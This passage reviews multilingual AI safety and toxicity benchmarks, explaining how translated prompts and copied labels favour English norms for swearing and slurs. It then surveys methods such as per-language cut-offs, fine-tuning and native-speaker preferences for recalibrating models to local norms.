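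Few benchmarks consist entirely of translations. Mustafa and Wu (2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety, in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*. Eight contained only native material, two only translations from English, and two only machine-generated text, while 25 combined these methods. They still call translation the dominant method, and some of the mixed sets rely on it heavily. Machine translations make up 77% of PolyGuard, a safety training set in 17 languages.

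*Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 studies from 2021 to mid-2025 and names eight that relied on automatic translation alone. About 60% of the studies used only automatic scoring, and just over half used language models as judges.

Datasets made specifically for studying toxic language depend less on translation. Dan and colleagues list 15 such datasets, classing ten as human-written and none as simply translated. But five of those ten are only in English.

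### How copied labels favour English standards

The imaginary language from earlier shows what goes wrong. Suppose that a researcher counts a word as offensive if English speakers rate its closest equivalent 5 or more, and copies that label to the translation:

| Word | English rating | Copied label | Native rating | Label from native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical swear word | 6 | Offensive | 2 | Not offensive |
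| Religious oath | 2 | Not offensive | 4 | Not offensive |
| Insult to someone's mother | 4 | Not offensive | 5 | Offensive |

A model that applies English ratings to the words matches all three copied labels, while one that agrees perfectly with native speakers matches only the label for the oath. If the researcher used native speakers' labels instead, the two models would swap scores. A developer who trained a model to do better on the translated test would be training it to judge words as English speakers do.

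Yong and colleagues discuss a Chinese word that literally means "dick" but can also praise a remarkable talent. If an English word list labels "dick" as offensive, a researcher might translate it literally and put the Chinese word into two messages, one insulting a colleague and the other telling a friend that her guitar solo was brilliant. Both messages would inherit the label "offensive". A model that flags both would score 100%, while one that flags only the insult would score 50%, even though it understood the Chinese better. Asking Chinese speakers to relabel the word wouldn't fix this, because the right label depends on the message.

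If a translator instead replaced the English c-word with a functional equivalent, the copied label would probably be right. But the test would then leave out *coño*, and a model that treats it as a grave obscenity would score no worse. Copied labels therefore can't reveal carry-over with either kind of translation, because literal translations make the mistake count as a correct answer and functional ones leave out the words that a model would misjudge.

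To check how often labels might change in translation, Al Sahili and colleagues had another model, Gemma 3, classify each English prompt and each translation as harmful or harmless without seeing the other versions. The two labels matched for 92.6% of all items and 99.2% of plain harmful requests, but for only about 90% of the items in two sets built around borderline cases. Borderline questions often depend on wording. An English question about how to "kill" a computer program is harmless, but a literal translation could sound strange or violent in a language that doesn't use the verb that way.

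These figures don't measure how many copied labels native speakers would reject. Gemma's labels differed from the original ones on 11.3% of the English prompts, so some of the mismatches are probably Gemma's mistakes. Gemma may also judge Turkish or Hindi words by English standards, in which case it will confirm copied labels that Turkish or Hindi speakers would change. Al Sahili and colleagues say that people who know both languages still need to check the translations.

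Replacing the copied labels with a classifier's scores causes other problems. *Aya Model* used Perspective to filter out toxic translations. Because Perspective gives German text high toxicity scores, a filter like this would remove more harmless prompts in German than in English.

### Prompts that translation removes or changes

Some prompts never reach the finished benchmark because the translator is a language model with safety training. Mustafa and Wu report that ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe content in SafetyBench, a test in English and Chinese, and altered some of the unsafe answers, so the developers switched to Baidu Translate. The developers also dropped a category of sensitive topics because the Chinese and English answers to political questions differed systematically.

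*SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) traces how other researchers made six Arabic test sets. For one set, the translation model refused to translate some of the English prompts, which left 754 harmful prompts in Arabic and skewed the set towards milder content. For another, human translators worked from Chinese into English and then into Arabic.

The same researchers used these sets and several English ones to build SalamahBench, which has 8,270 harmful prompts in formal Arabic and five regional varieties. Gemini 3.5 Flash translated each prompt and revised its own draft, and a second model checked for refusals. It found 157 among the translations into regional varieties, about 0.4% of them. Retries or a different translator resolved all but two. Dropping the refused prompts would have removed only a small share, but it would tend to remove the most severe ones. In a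 test of swearing, those would probably include the words at the top of native speakers' ranking.

SalamahBench has a more serious limitation for studying swearing. Arabic speakers use formal Arabic mainly in writing and official settings, and talk to each other in regional varieties. Some of the source prompts were in regional Arabic, but the team converted everything to formal Arabic before translating it into the five varieties. An Egyptian swear word in a source prompt might therefore not reappear in the Egyptian translation. Native speakers audited 120 of the Egyptian translations, which is too few to show what happened to individual swear words.

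The labels in SalamahBench have a better basis than copied labels. Two models judged each formal Arabic prompt, and people resolved any disagreements and checked that every prompt was really harmful. The regional versions use the same labels as the formal ones. SalamahBench includes only harmful prompts, so it can't show whether a model is too strict about harmless ones. Many other benchmarks have the same gap. Mustafa and Wu found that only five of 27 safety benchmarks systematically measured mistaken refusals or flags.

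Testing several varieties did reveal differences that formal Arabic alone would have hidden. These are the average shares of answers that a classifier called unsafe or controversial, giving each type of harm equal weight:

| Model | Formal Arabic | Average of five regional varieties |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 7.4% | 6.6% |
| Fanar 2 | 11.4% | 12.9% |
| Karnak 1 | 21.5% | 25.4% |

The change for ALLaM 2 could be chance, but the other two models did worse in the Arabic that people speak.

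Ordinary translation errors can also change a test. Al Sahili and colleagues found that 1.2% of their translated items had passed the automatic format checks but were still in English. In two of the seven sets, 978 of 6,820 translations failed those checks at first, some because messages were missing, and retries fixed all but four. Mustafa and Wu report that in LinguaSafe, a benchmark in 12 languages, the translation error rate in Bengali fell from 71% to 12% when a language model rewrote the machine translations and people refined them.

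### Words and harms with no English original

Translating an English test can't add words that English lacks, so the Dutch compounds built on disease names would never appear, and neither would most Italian blasphemies. Sometimes English has the word but not the offensive meaning. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which people in South-East Asia use to disparage someone of Asian descent who has adopted Western values. An English test might well mention bananas as fruit, and its translations would keep the label "harmless".

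These omissions all favour the model, because a translated test can't show whether the model misses harsh local words that have no English equivalent. A model could therefore get a perfect score while missing much of the worst language in Dutch or Italian.

Translated benchmarks can also omit whole subjects. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) points out that they inherit their categories of harm from English, and instead uses 25 types of harm specific to each country. Mustafa and Wu describe an Indonesian benchmark with seven local categories that two widely used lists of harms lack. The seven include regional separatism and distortions of the national philosophy.

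*Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts* compares two versions of each prompt in Japanese, Thai, Korean and Khmer: a direct translation and a version adapted to local culture. The adapted prompts drew more unsafe answers in all 16 combinations of language and model, by an average of 9.3 percentage points. Direct translations therefore made these models look safer than they were with local prompts. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of local culture, because adapting a prompt can also make it more detailed or more natural.

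### Transcreated prompts with new labels

*RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of about 1,100 toxic prompts in each of 28 languages. The team built it by transcreation, which means rewriting a text for another language so that it keeps an effect that literal translation would lose. They started with 1,000 unfinished English sentences, mostly about American subjects because they came from Reddit. One professional translator per language rewrote them, using local references where possible. In Haitian French, for example, George Washington could become Toussaint Louverture. The translators left many well-known names, such as Donald Trump, unchanged, and nobody recorded how many prompts were given local references.

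The researchers also collected new labels instead of copying the English ones. Professional annotators who hadn't done the rewriting scored every prompt from 1 to 5 for overall toxicity and from 1 to 3 for each of seven specific harms. Their agreement averaged 0.62 on weighted kappa, a measure that counts near misses as partial agreement.

Ten models from 2023 and 2024 then labelled the same prompts. Their labels often matched the annotators' exactly, but agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was much lower because most of the prompts are toxic. Llama Guard had the highest raw accuracy but the second-lowest kappa. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest kappa, 0.22 below the annotators' agreement with each other.

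The models recognised violence, sexual content and insults fairly well. They agreed poorly with people on overall toxicity and on subtle harms such as microaggressions, which are slights that aren't openly hostile. Like the models in the Bangla study, they also tended to give higher scores than people did. Gemma 2B labelled up to 40% of the harmless texts as harmful.

RTP-LX is less useful for studying taboo words than this design suggests. Each language except English also has 50 to 100 prompts about local sensitivities, such as the monarchy in Thailand, but the people who wrote them had to avoid profanity because a simple word search could catch it. The swearing is in the transcreated prompts, where translators tried to preserve the effect of the original. English and native ratings of those prompts should therefore be similar. This makes it hard to tell which ranking a model follows, as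 with the Bangla pairs that Habib and colleagues matched for severity. When annotators were unsure, they could also consult a single set of values for all languages, which may have reduced some local differences in the ratings.

### Prompts collected from local text

In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), researchers in Singapore, started with comments from local web forums instead of English prompts. The comments were in Singlish, an English-based creole. The researchers turned some into requests and had language models write further examples to fool existing safety filters. The resulting benchmark, RabakBench, has 1,341 Singlish texts.

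Six people fluent in Singlish labelled 50 of the texts. The team picked the three language models that agreed with them most, each with a kappa of about 0.7 with the human consensus, and used the models' majority vote to label the whole set. GPT-4o mini then translated the texts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, using 20 examples per language that professional translators had agreed on in workshops.

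Chua and colleagues copied the Singlish labels to the translations. This creates the same circularity as copying labels from English. If a Malay word is milder than the Singlish word it translates, a model that judges it correctly is scored as wrong. The risk is probably smaller than with English, because many Singaporeans switch between these languages every day and the translators tried to preserve how harmful each text was.

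The team tested 13 safety filters. They scored them with F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are really harmful with the share of harmful texts that the filter catches (100 is perfect):

| Filter | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |
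| Perspective | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 |

An F1 score near zero means that the filter caught almost no unsafe texts, so the Tamil results suggest a failure to recognize unsafe content in that language. High scores are harder to interpret because 76.6% of the texts are unsafe. A filter that flagged every text would score about 86.7, higher than the best average in the test (82.3). F1 on this set is therefore a poor measure of whether a filter wrongly flags harmless slang.

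In one example from Chua and colleagues, most of the filters flagged a Singlish phrase about jumping onto the train tracks as a sign of self-harm, though local people recognise it as a way of expressing frustration. The filters may have treated the phrase as standard English, or they may flag any mention of jumping in front of a train.

For research on swearing, each benchmark has a different gap:

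| Benchmark | Source of the prompts | Source of the labels | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Sahili and colleagues' collection | English sets in machine translation | English originals | No local labels |
| RTP-LX | English prompts that professionals rewrote, plus local ones | Human annotators for each language | No profanity in the local prompts |
| RabakBench | Singlish forum comments and model-written texts | Models that agreed with people, then copied from Singlish | One level for all insults |
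| SalamahBench | Existing sets converted to formal Arabic | Models and people, then copied from formal Arabic | No harmless prompts |

Mustafa and Wu gave RTP-LX and RabakBench their joint highest score for overall design, 14 out of 18. These scores are a rough guide, since a second reviewer gave exactly the same mark only 51% of the time. Neither benchmark has ratings of individual swear words, so they could not replace the norms that Sulpizio and colleagues collected.

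### When translation works well

Translation is cheap. Al Sahili and colleagues projected a cost of $97, which would have paid for about five hours of work by the lowest-paid of RTP-LX's translators, who earned between $19 and $54 an hour. By contrast, Mustafa and Wu report that it took more than 20 institutions to build a hate-speech dataset in 15 African languages. Local authorship doesn't guarantee a representative test, though. About two-thirds of the contributors to one Arabic set, written by native speakers from eight countries, came from Egypt.

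Translation also lets researchers compare languages item by item. If German speakers wrote one test and Italian speakers another, a higher refusal rate in German could mean that the German prompts were more harmful. Al Sahili and colleagues gave two small models from 2024 the same questions in 12 languages. Llama 3.1 refused 97.5% of the unsafe questions in English but only 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen2.5 refused 6.4% of the safe questions in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages.

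Poor translation doesn't seem to explain most gaps of this kind. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) reports that translation quality varied much less between languages than its measure of the downsides of safety training did. Translating the material back into English before judging it made almost no difference on average. But Nawal and colleagues found that when requests had been in Igbo or Swahili, GPT-4o labelled more of the replies harmful after machine translation into English. Either GPT-4o had missed harm in the original language or the translation had made the replies sound worse.

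Whether a copied label is safe to use depends on the harm. Translation suits requests that are dangerous in any language, such as instructions for building a bomb or defrauding a pensioner, so the near-perfect match for plain harmful requests in Al Sahili and colleagues' check is expected. The label on an insult, a blasphemy or a sexual word depends on how speakers of that language react to it, which translation can't establish. The Aya Red-teaming dataset already makes a similar distinction. According to *XL-SafetyBench*, people wrote its prompts directly in eight languages and marked each harm as "global" or "local".

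For everything else, researchers could keep the translated prompts and replace only the labels. Native speakers would judge each translation without seeing the English label. This would take far less time than writing a new test, and researchers could still compare items one by one.

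## Methods for recalibrating models to local norms

Developers can use native speakers' judgements to correct a model as well as to test it. The number of judgements they need depends on the error. If a model rates every Spanish swear word too harshly, a few dozen ratings will show by how much. If it ranks the words in the wrong order of offensiveness, developers need information about individual words and often have to train the model further.

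### Separate cut-offs and rescaling

The easiest correction is to set a separate cut-off for each language. A forum has native speakers label a few hundred of its comments, runs the same comments through the classifier, and picks the cut-off that best balances missed abuse against wrongful removals. That balance can differ widely between tools, even at the same cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the Singaporean classifier in *LionGuard* (2024) caught 81% of harmful texts, and 63% of its flags were correct. OpenAI's moderation service caught 56%, but 74% of its flags were correct.

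Rescaling changes the scores themselves. A researcher takes words that native speakers have rated and finds the numbers a and b that bring a + b × (the model's rating) closest to the native ratings. The method requires native ratings on a numbered scale, like the Dutch ones, rather than best-worst scores.

Neither method changes the order of the words if b is positive. Suppose the leaning model from the six-word example rated words A to F at 4.5, 4, 3.5, 6, 5 and 5.5, while native speakers rated them 1 to 6. Doubling the model's ratings and subtracting 6 gives 3, 2, 1, 6, 4 and 5. This removes the level error, since the average now matches the native average of 3.5. But the ranks are unchanged, so the squared rank differences still add up to 14 and the correlation with native speakers is still 0.60.

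A cut-off may still be good enough. If the forum wants to remove D, E and F, a cut-off between 3 and 4 works perfectly, because the model rates those three words highest. If it wants to remove only E and F, no cut-off will work, because the model rates D above both. A cut-off also can't separate words with tied scores, like those in Perspective's German scores.

Applying a separate correction to each type of word can change how the words rank. If a model overrates all sexual words by two points because of cue reaction, subtracting two points from their scores will move them back below the religious oaths they had wrongly overtaken, but it won't fix the order among the sexual words themselves. If the model had overrated only the anatomical ones, the same subtraction would make the ratings of the other sexual insults too mild.

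### Native ratings in the prompt

A researcher can also give the model some native ratings along with the question. Conde and colleagues tried this when they asked models how familiar English words are. Their best prompt overall included three example ratings on a scale of 1 to 7: "imam" (2), "theology" (4) and "fridge" (7). They suggest keeping such examples only if they clearly improve the match with human ratings, for instance by raising the correlation by 0.05.

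A prompt that rates a terrible slur 7 and a word for "silly" 1 shows the model how to use the scale, which mostly addresses level errors. To correct the model's ranking, the examples should include words that English speakers would rank differently from local speakers, such as *coño* and an Italian blasphemy. Even then, the model may copy those ratings and still misjudge other words.

Evidence from online communities suggests that a few examples don't teach a model much about local norms. Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VASTU*, used 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities. Models had to predict whether a comment was among the 5% that its community voted highest or in the bottom 70%. The scores below show how well each method separated the two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

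| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without examples | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o with three labelled examples from the community | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o with a description of the community and the preceding comment | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned on the community's comments | 0.65 |
| ModernBERT, a small classifier, trained on all 15 communities together | 0.73 |
| ModernBERT, trained separately for each community | 0.74 |

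Goyal and colleagues conclude that models need training on each community's own data. Their results support training in general more clearly than training on each community separately, because ModernBERT did almost as well when trained on all the communities at once. Popularity is also a poor measure of offensiveness, since a polite comment can be too dull to attract votes. And three examples are very few, given that a prompt could easily hold every rated taboo word in Spanish.

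Written rules are another option, but *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) found that prompted models were only moderately accurate at enforcing them and struggled with rules peculiar to one community. Prompting in the local language is no substitute for ratings either. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), switching from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish lowered the cultural accuracy of nearly all 26 models, perhaps because they were weaker in those languages. By contrast, *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) found that models answered questions about Arab, Chinese and Japanese culture better in the local language. In the study of everyday norms, local-language prompts made the models' estimates differ more between societies but did not always make them more accurate.

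### Fine-tuning on native ratings

Fine-tuning stores information about local norms in the model's parameters. The developer asks the model to rate a word, compares the answer with the native speakers' average, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference. Conde and colleagues recommend about 3,000 rated words, with 1,800 for training and 1,200 for testing, although smaller sets may also help. They describe a model trained on 2,000 human ratings to estimate the age at which Spanish speakers learn each word. Its estimates for new words agreed with people's ratings as closely as different groups of people agreed with each other.

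They also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on familiarity ratings for 1,500 English words and tested it on another 1,045, using two older surveys of the same words. Training on one survey raised the correlation with that survey by about 0.10, but with the other by only 0.03 or 0.04. More than half of the improvement therefore came from learning what was peculiar to one survey, such as its raters or instructions.

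Fine-tuning on English ratings didn't carry over well to other languages. When Conde and colleagues tested a model fine-tuned on English familiarity ratings with Spanish, German and Dutch words, the results got gradually worse, though the researchers give no figures. Each language therefore needs its own ratings, especially for taboo words, where English ratings would teach the model the same English ranking of offensiveness that the developer wants to remove.

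Few languages have enough rated taboo words to fine-tune a model. Even the longest lists that Sulpizio and colleagues collected might leave only 150 words for training and 100 for testing. The lists also omit words that few participants mentioned, so rare but vicious slurs may be missing. Such gaps can distort a model's estimates. For example, Spanish raters put every word learned after the age of 11 into a single category, and the model fine-tuned on their ratings estimated that people learn all such words at 10 or 11. A model trained without ratings for the worst slurs might similarly rate them as no worse than the strongest word on its list.

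Model judges can also be trained on native speakers' judgements. Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, used a dataset in which 20 systems had rewritten toxic sentences politely in nine languages, and native speakers had judged whether the original or the rewrite was more toxic. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the judgements for 14 systems and tested it on the other six. It matched the native speakers better than any other method in Amharic, Chinese, English, German and Ukrainian. But all the systems had rewritten the same 100 sentences per language, so the model had already seen the originals in training. The test therefore shows that it can assess new systems, but leaves open whether it can assess new insults.

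### Training classifiers on local text

Training a moderation classifier requires labelled comments rather than rated words. For *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) collected comments from Singaporean forums and labelled them using the three language models that agreed best with human raters, much as was done for RabakBench. They then trained a small classifier, which takes less than two minutes to retrain. For some harms it learns two levels of severity, so that anything it classifies as hate speech is also classified as discriminatory.

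Training on local comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3%, compared with 45.3% for public English datasets alone and 81.5% for both together. The local comments in the final training set outnumber the English texts by more than five to one, so the amount of data may explain some of the difference. Comments that GPT-4o mini had translated into Malay and Tamil made the classifier worse, and Tan and colleagues suspect that translation had removed some of their toxicity. On 391 new test cases written by native speakers, the classifier beat its nearest rival by 8.3 points in Malay and 2.4 in Chinese, but it remained mediocre in Tamil.

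Most developers don't have 20,000 local comments for every language, so some have tried to adapt English data automatically. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, describe how a team at Nvidia did this for eight languages:

1. A language model picked out the English examples that depended on a particular culture.
2. Another model replaced their names, festivals, idioms and other references with ones from the target culture, still in English.
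3. Four models labelled each adapted example as safe or unsafe, and the team kept it only if the majority agreed with the original English label.
4. Google Translate put the examples into the target language and back into English, and the team discarded those whose label had changed.

The third step discards the examples needed to recalibrate a model for swearing. If an insult that is unsafe in English becomes harmless after adaptation for Spain, the filter removes it. The classifier therefore learns Spanish names and festivals, but not which words are milder in Spain. Cultural adaptation raised the average F1 only slightly, from 81.69 with plain translation to 82.78. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't cover linguistic differences and may miss harms specific to a culture.

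Local training isn't always better than translation. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes a study in which translating texts into English and classifying them there worked better than multilingual classifiers for most languages with little training text. Translation can help catch threats that a multilingual classifier misses, because an English classifier will recognise them if they are translated well. But translation can't adjust the scores to local norms, because the English classifier scores every word by English standards.

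### Preference examples from native speakers

A model that has learned to rate *coño* as mild may still refuse to write it. To change what it writes, developers need examples of good and bad answers. Native speakers might compare two Spanish subtitles for an angry line, one with *coño* and one with a polite substitute, and choose the one that suits the scene. Developers can then train the model on these choices with direct preference optimisation. The examples should include cases where native speakers prefer the milder version, or the model may simply learn to swear more.

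Guo and colleagues have tested this method on questions about culture in general. Native speakers of Arabic, Chinese and Japanese rated nine models' answers to 3,490 questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of the best and worst answers to each training question. Gemma 2's average score rose from 6.49 to 6.89 on questions about Chinese culture and from 5.33 to 5.84 on questions about Arab culture. Training on the native speakers' preferences also worked better than training on general preference datasets 3 to 17 times as large.

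According to Guo and colleagues, models that knew little about a culture hardly improved. Mistral 7B fits this pattern, rising from 3.53 to 3.61 on Chinese culture. But weak initial knowledge doesn't reliably prevent improvement, since another of the four models started almost as low, at 3.78, and made the largest gain of all, reaching 4.88.

In the category closest to swearing, which covered proverbs, slang and other questions about language, two of the four models scored lower in Japanese after training. Each category had only 30 test questions, so the drops could be due to chance. Still, general cultural training may not improve a model's grasp of slang.

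Many "local" preference datasets don't contain native speakers' preferences. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) used prompts that native speakers wrote for the Aya Red-teaming dataset, but GPT-4 chose the preferred answers for training. If GPT-4 judged swearing by English standards, its choices would have passed those standards on to the trained models.

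### Checking that the correction worked

A fair test uses words the model hasn't trained on. Words that share a root should be kept together in either the training set or the test set. Spanish has many words and phrases built on *coño*, for example, and if random selection puts some in each set, the model can do well by recognising the root. The test set also needs plenty of words that Spanish and English speakers rank differently. If the correction has reduced carry-over from English, the model's correlation with native Spanish speakers should rise on these words, and its partial correlation with the English ranking should fall.

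Conde and colleagues warn against trying dozens of methods on the same test words and reporting the best result, because one of them will look good by luck. They advise holding some words back until the end or collecting new ratings then.

The test ratings should come from different people, because a model can learn the peculiarities of one group of raters, as it did in the familiarity experiment. Conde and colleagues say that 10 to 20 raters are usually enough and recommend a reliability of at least 0.8. If r is the reliability with the current raters, the number needed is the current number multiplied by:

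0.8 × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − 0.8))

With 12 raters and a reliability of 0.6, the multiplier is 0.32 / 0.12, or about 2.7, so the researcher needs 32 raters. The guide's figure of 19 is an arithmetic error.

The researcher should check severe slurs separately, because the overall correlation can hide a serious mistake. Suppose a model ranks 100 words perfectly by offensiveness, and recalibration then moves the worst slur down to 50th place. The rank correlation falls only from 1 to about 0.985. A developer would see no problem in that figure, but a moderation system using the new ratings might let the slur through.

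Testing a model on a short list of slurs gives limited reassurance. If it recognises all 20 slurs in a sample, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (the 95% upper confidence limit). With 100 slurs and no misses, that limit is 3%. Researchers should also test the slurs in sentences, and check refusals and flags as well as ratings, since correcting one of these behaviours may leave the others unchanged.

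### Whose norms should count

All of these methods need ratings from native speakers, and someone has to choose the raters. A single correction for Spanish would average the differing views of speakers in Spain and Chile. Separate corrections would be more accurate but would need twice the data, and a company often knows a user's language but not where the user comes from.

The developer must also choose whether to calibrate the model to ratings of personal offence or of social taboo. Tabooness seems the better guide for a broadcaster's subtitles, because the broadcaster wants to know what the public considers unacceptable. For an insult in a private chat, how offensive the recipient would find it matters more. The choice affects how severe the ratings are as well as how the words rank. Dutch students thought society minded taboo words more than they themselves did, so a model that fits one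 set of their ratings will be too strict or too lenient by the other.

The hardest choice is whether to calibrate to the average rater or to the people a word targets. Suppose that 10% of raters belong to a minority and rate a slur against them 7 for offensiveness, while everyone else rates it 3. The average is 3.4, so a system that removes words rated 5 or more will leave the slur up. Reporting the minority's average separately would reveal the disagreement, but it wouldn't settle which rating the system should use.

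Models may already agree more with some groups than with others. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* compared two 2024 models with about 220,000 human labels for offensive language and hate speech. In every dataset that included Black raters, both models agreed more with White raters than with Black raters. But race and gender alone explained very little of the agreement. The rater's sensitivity, the level of agreement within the rater's group, and the difficulty of labelling the text explained far more. White people made up 62% to 83% of the raters in each dataset, so their average ratings probably contained less noise, which would raise the correlation even if the models favoured no group.

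Khalid, Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Suum Cuique*, proposed judging taboo from a community's own usage instead of asking raters. They reasoned that communities discourage taboo language, so an expression that members use very often is unlikely to be taboo among them. For each of five American communities, they trained a classifier on comments from its Reddit forums to estimate how likely a text was to come from that community.

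They then looked at comments that three toxicity classifiers, including Perspective, had flagged. If the flags had matched community norms, comments more typical of a community should have received lower toxicity scores. Instead, all three classifiers gave higher scores to comments more typical of African American forums, and two of the three did the same for South Asian forums.

To test the method, Khalid and colleagues asked two members of each community to judge flagged comments that were highly typical of their community. Both South Asian raters rejected the flag on 60 of 78 comments. Both African American raters rejected it on 27 of 80 and accepted it on 31. The method therefore seems to have worked much better for the South Asian community, though only four people rated the comments.

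Common usage is also a poor guide when the people who use a word aren't the ones it hurts. Khalid and colleagues mention an investment forum whose members call themselves "autistic", a usage that most of Reddit treats as derogatory. Autistic people elsewhere may well object. On a racist forum, slurs would be typical, so the method would treat them as acceptable there. The researchers suggested using their scores only to send doubtful flags to a community member for review. That could save harmless comments, but it wouldn't find local insults that the toxicity classifier had missed.

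### A common floor for slurs and threats

Local ratings can make a model worse for minorities. If most people in a place see nothing wrong with a slur against a small ethnic group, a model that matches the average local rating will treat it as mild. One safeguard is to set a minimum severity, or floor, for slurs and threats in every language. With a floor of 6 on a seven-point scale, a slur with a local rating of 3 would count as 6, while *coño* would keep its local rating because it is neither a slur nor a threat. The floor overrides some local ratings on the grounds that a majority shouldn't decide how much abuse a minority has to accept.

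Training a model on local harms needn't weaken its protection against harms that people recognise everywhere. In experiments by Aakanksha and colleagues, a 2024 model trained only on local harms gave 77.8% fewer harmful answers to prompts about these universal harms. That reduction was 11.6 percentage points larger than the one from training on the universal harms themselves. GPT-4 judged the answers for harm in general, and the model might also have become too cautious about harmless swearing.

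The main objection to a common floor is that a model can apply it only to words it recognises as slurs. "Banana" and "coconut" look harmless to anyone who doesn't know how people use them in South-East Asia or New Zealand. Aakanksha and colleagues collected local prompts, including a question in Filipino about why the Badjao shouldn't get an education. It contains no offensive word, and a reader can see the harm only by knowing that the Badjao are an indigenous group long excluded from schooling. Judging threats also takes local knowledge, since the Singlish phrase about jumping onto the train tracks usually expresses frustration.

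A floor that looks only at words would also punish some of the people it is meant to protect. In the study by Khalid and colleagues, both African American raters saw nothing offensive in a tweet that used a form of the n-word to remark on how depressed an app's users were. A developer could apply one principle everywhere, that nobody should face abuse for their ethnicity, and let local speakers decide which words and uses violate it. Those speakers would have to include members of the targeted groups and revise their decisions as usage changed. Users would also need a way to challenge moderation decisions. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues similarly that, in community moderation generally, written rules in a prompt can't replace deliberation, appeals and people who know the community's values.
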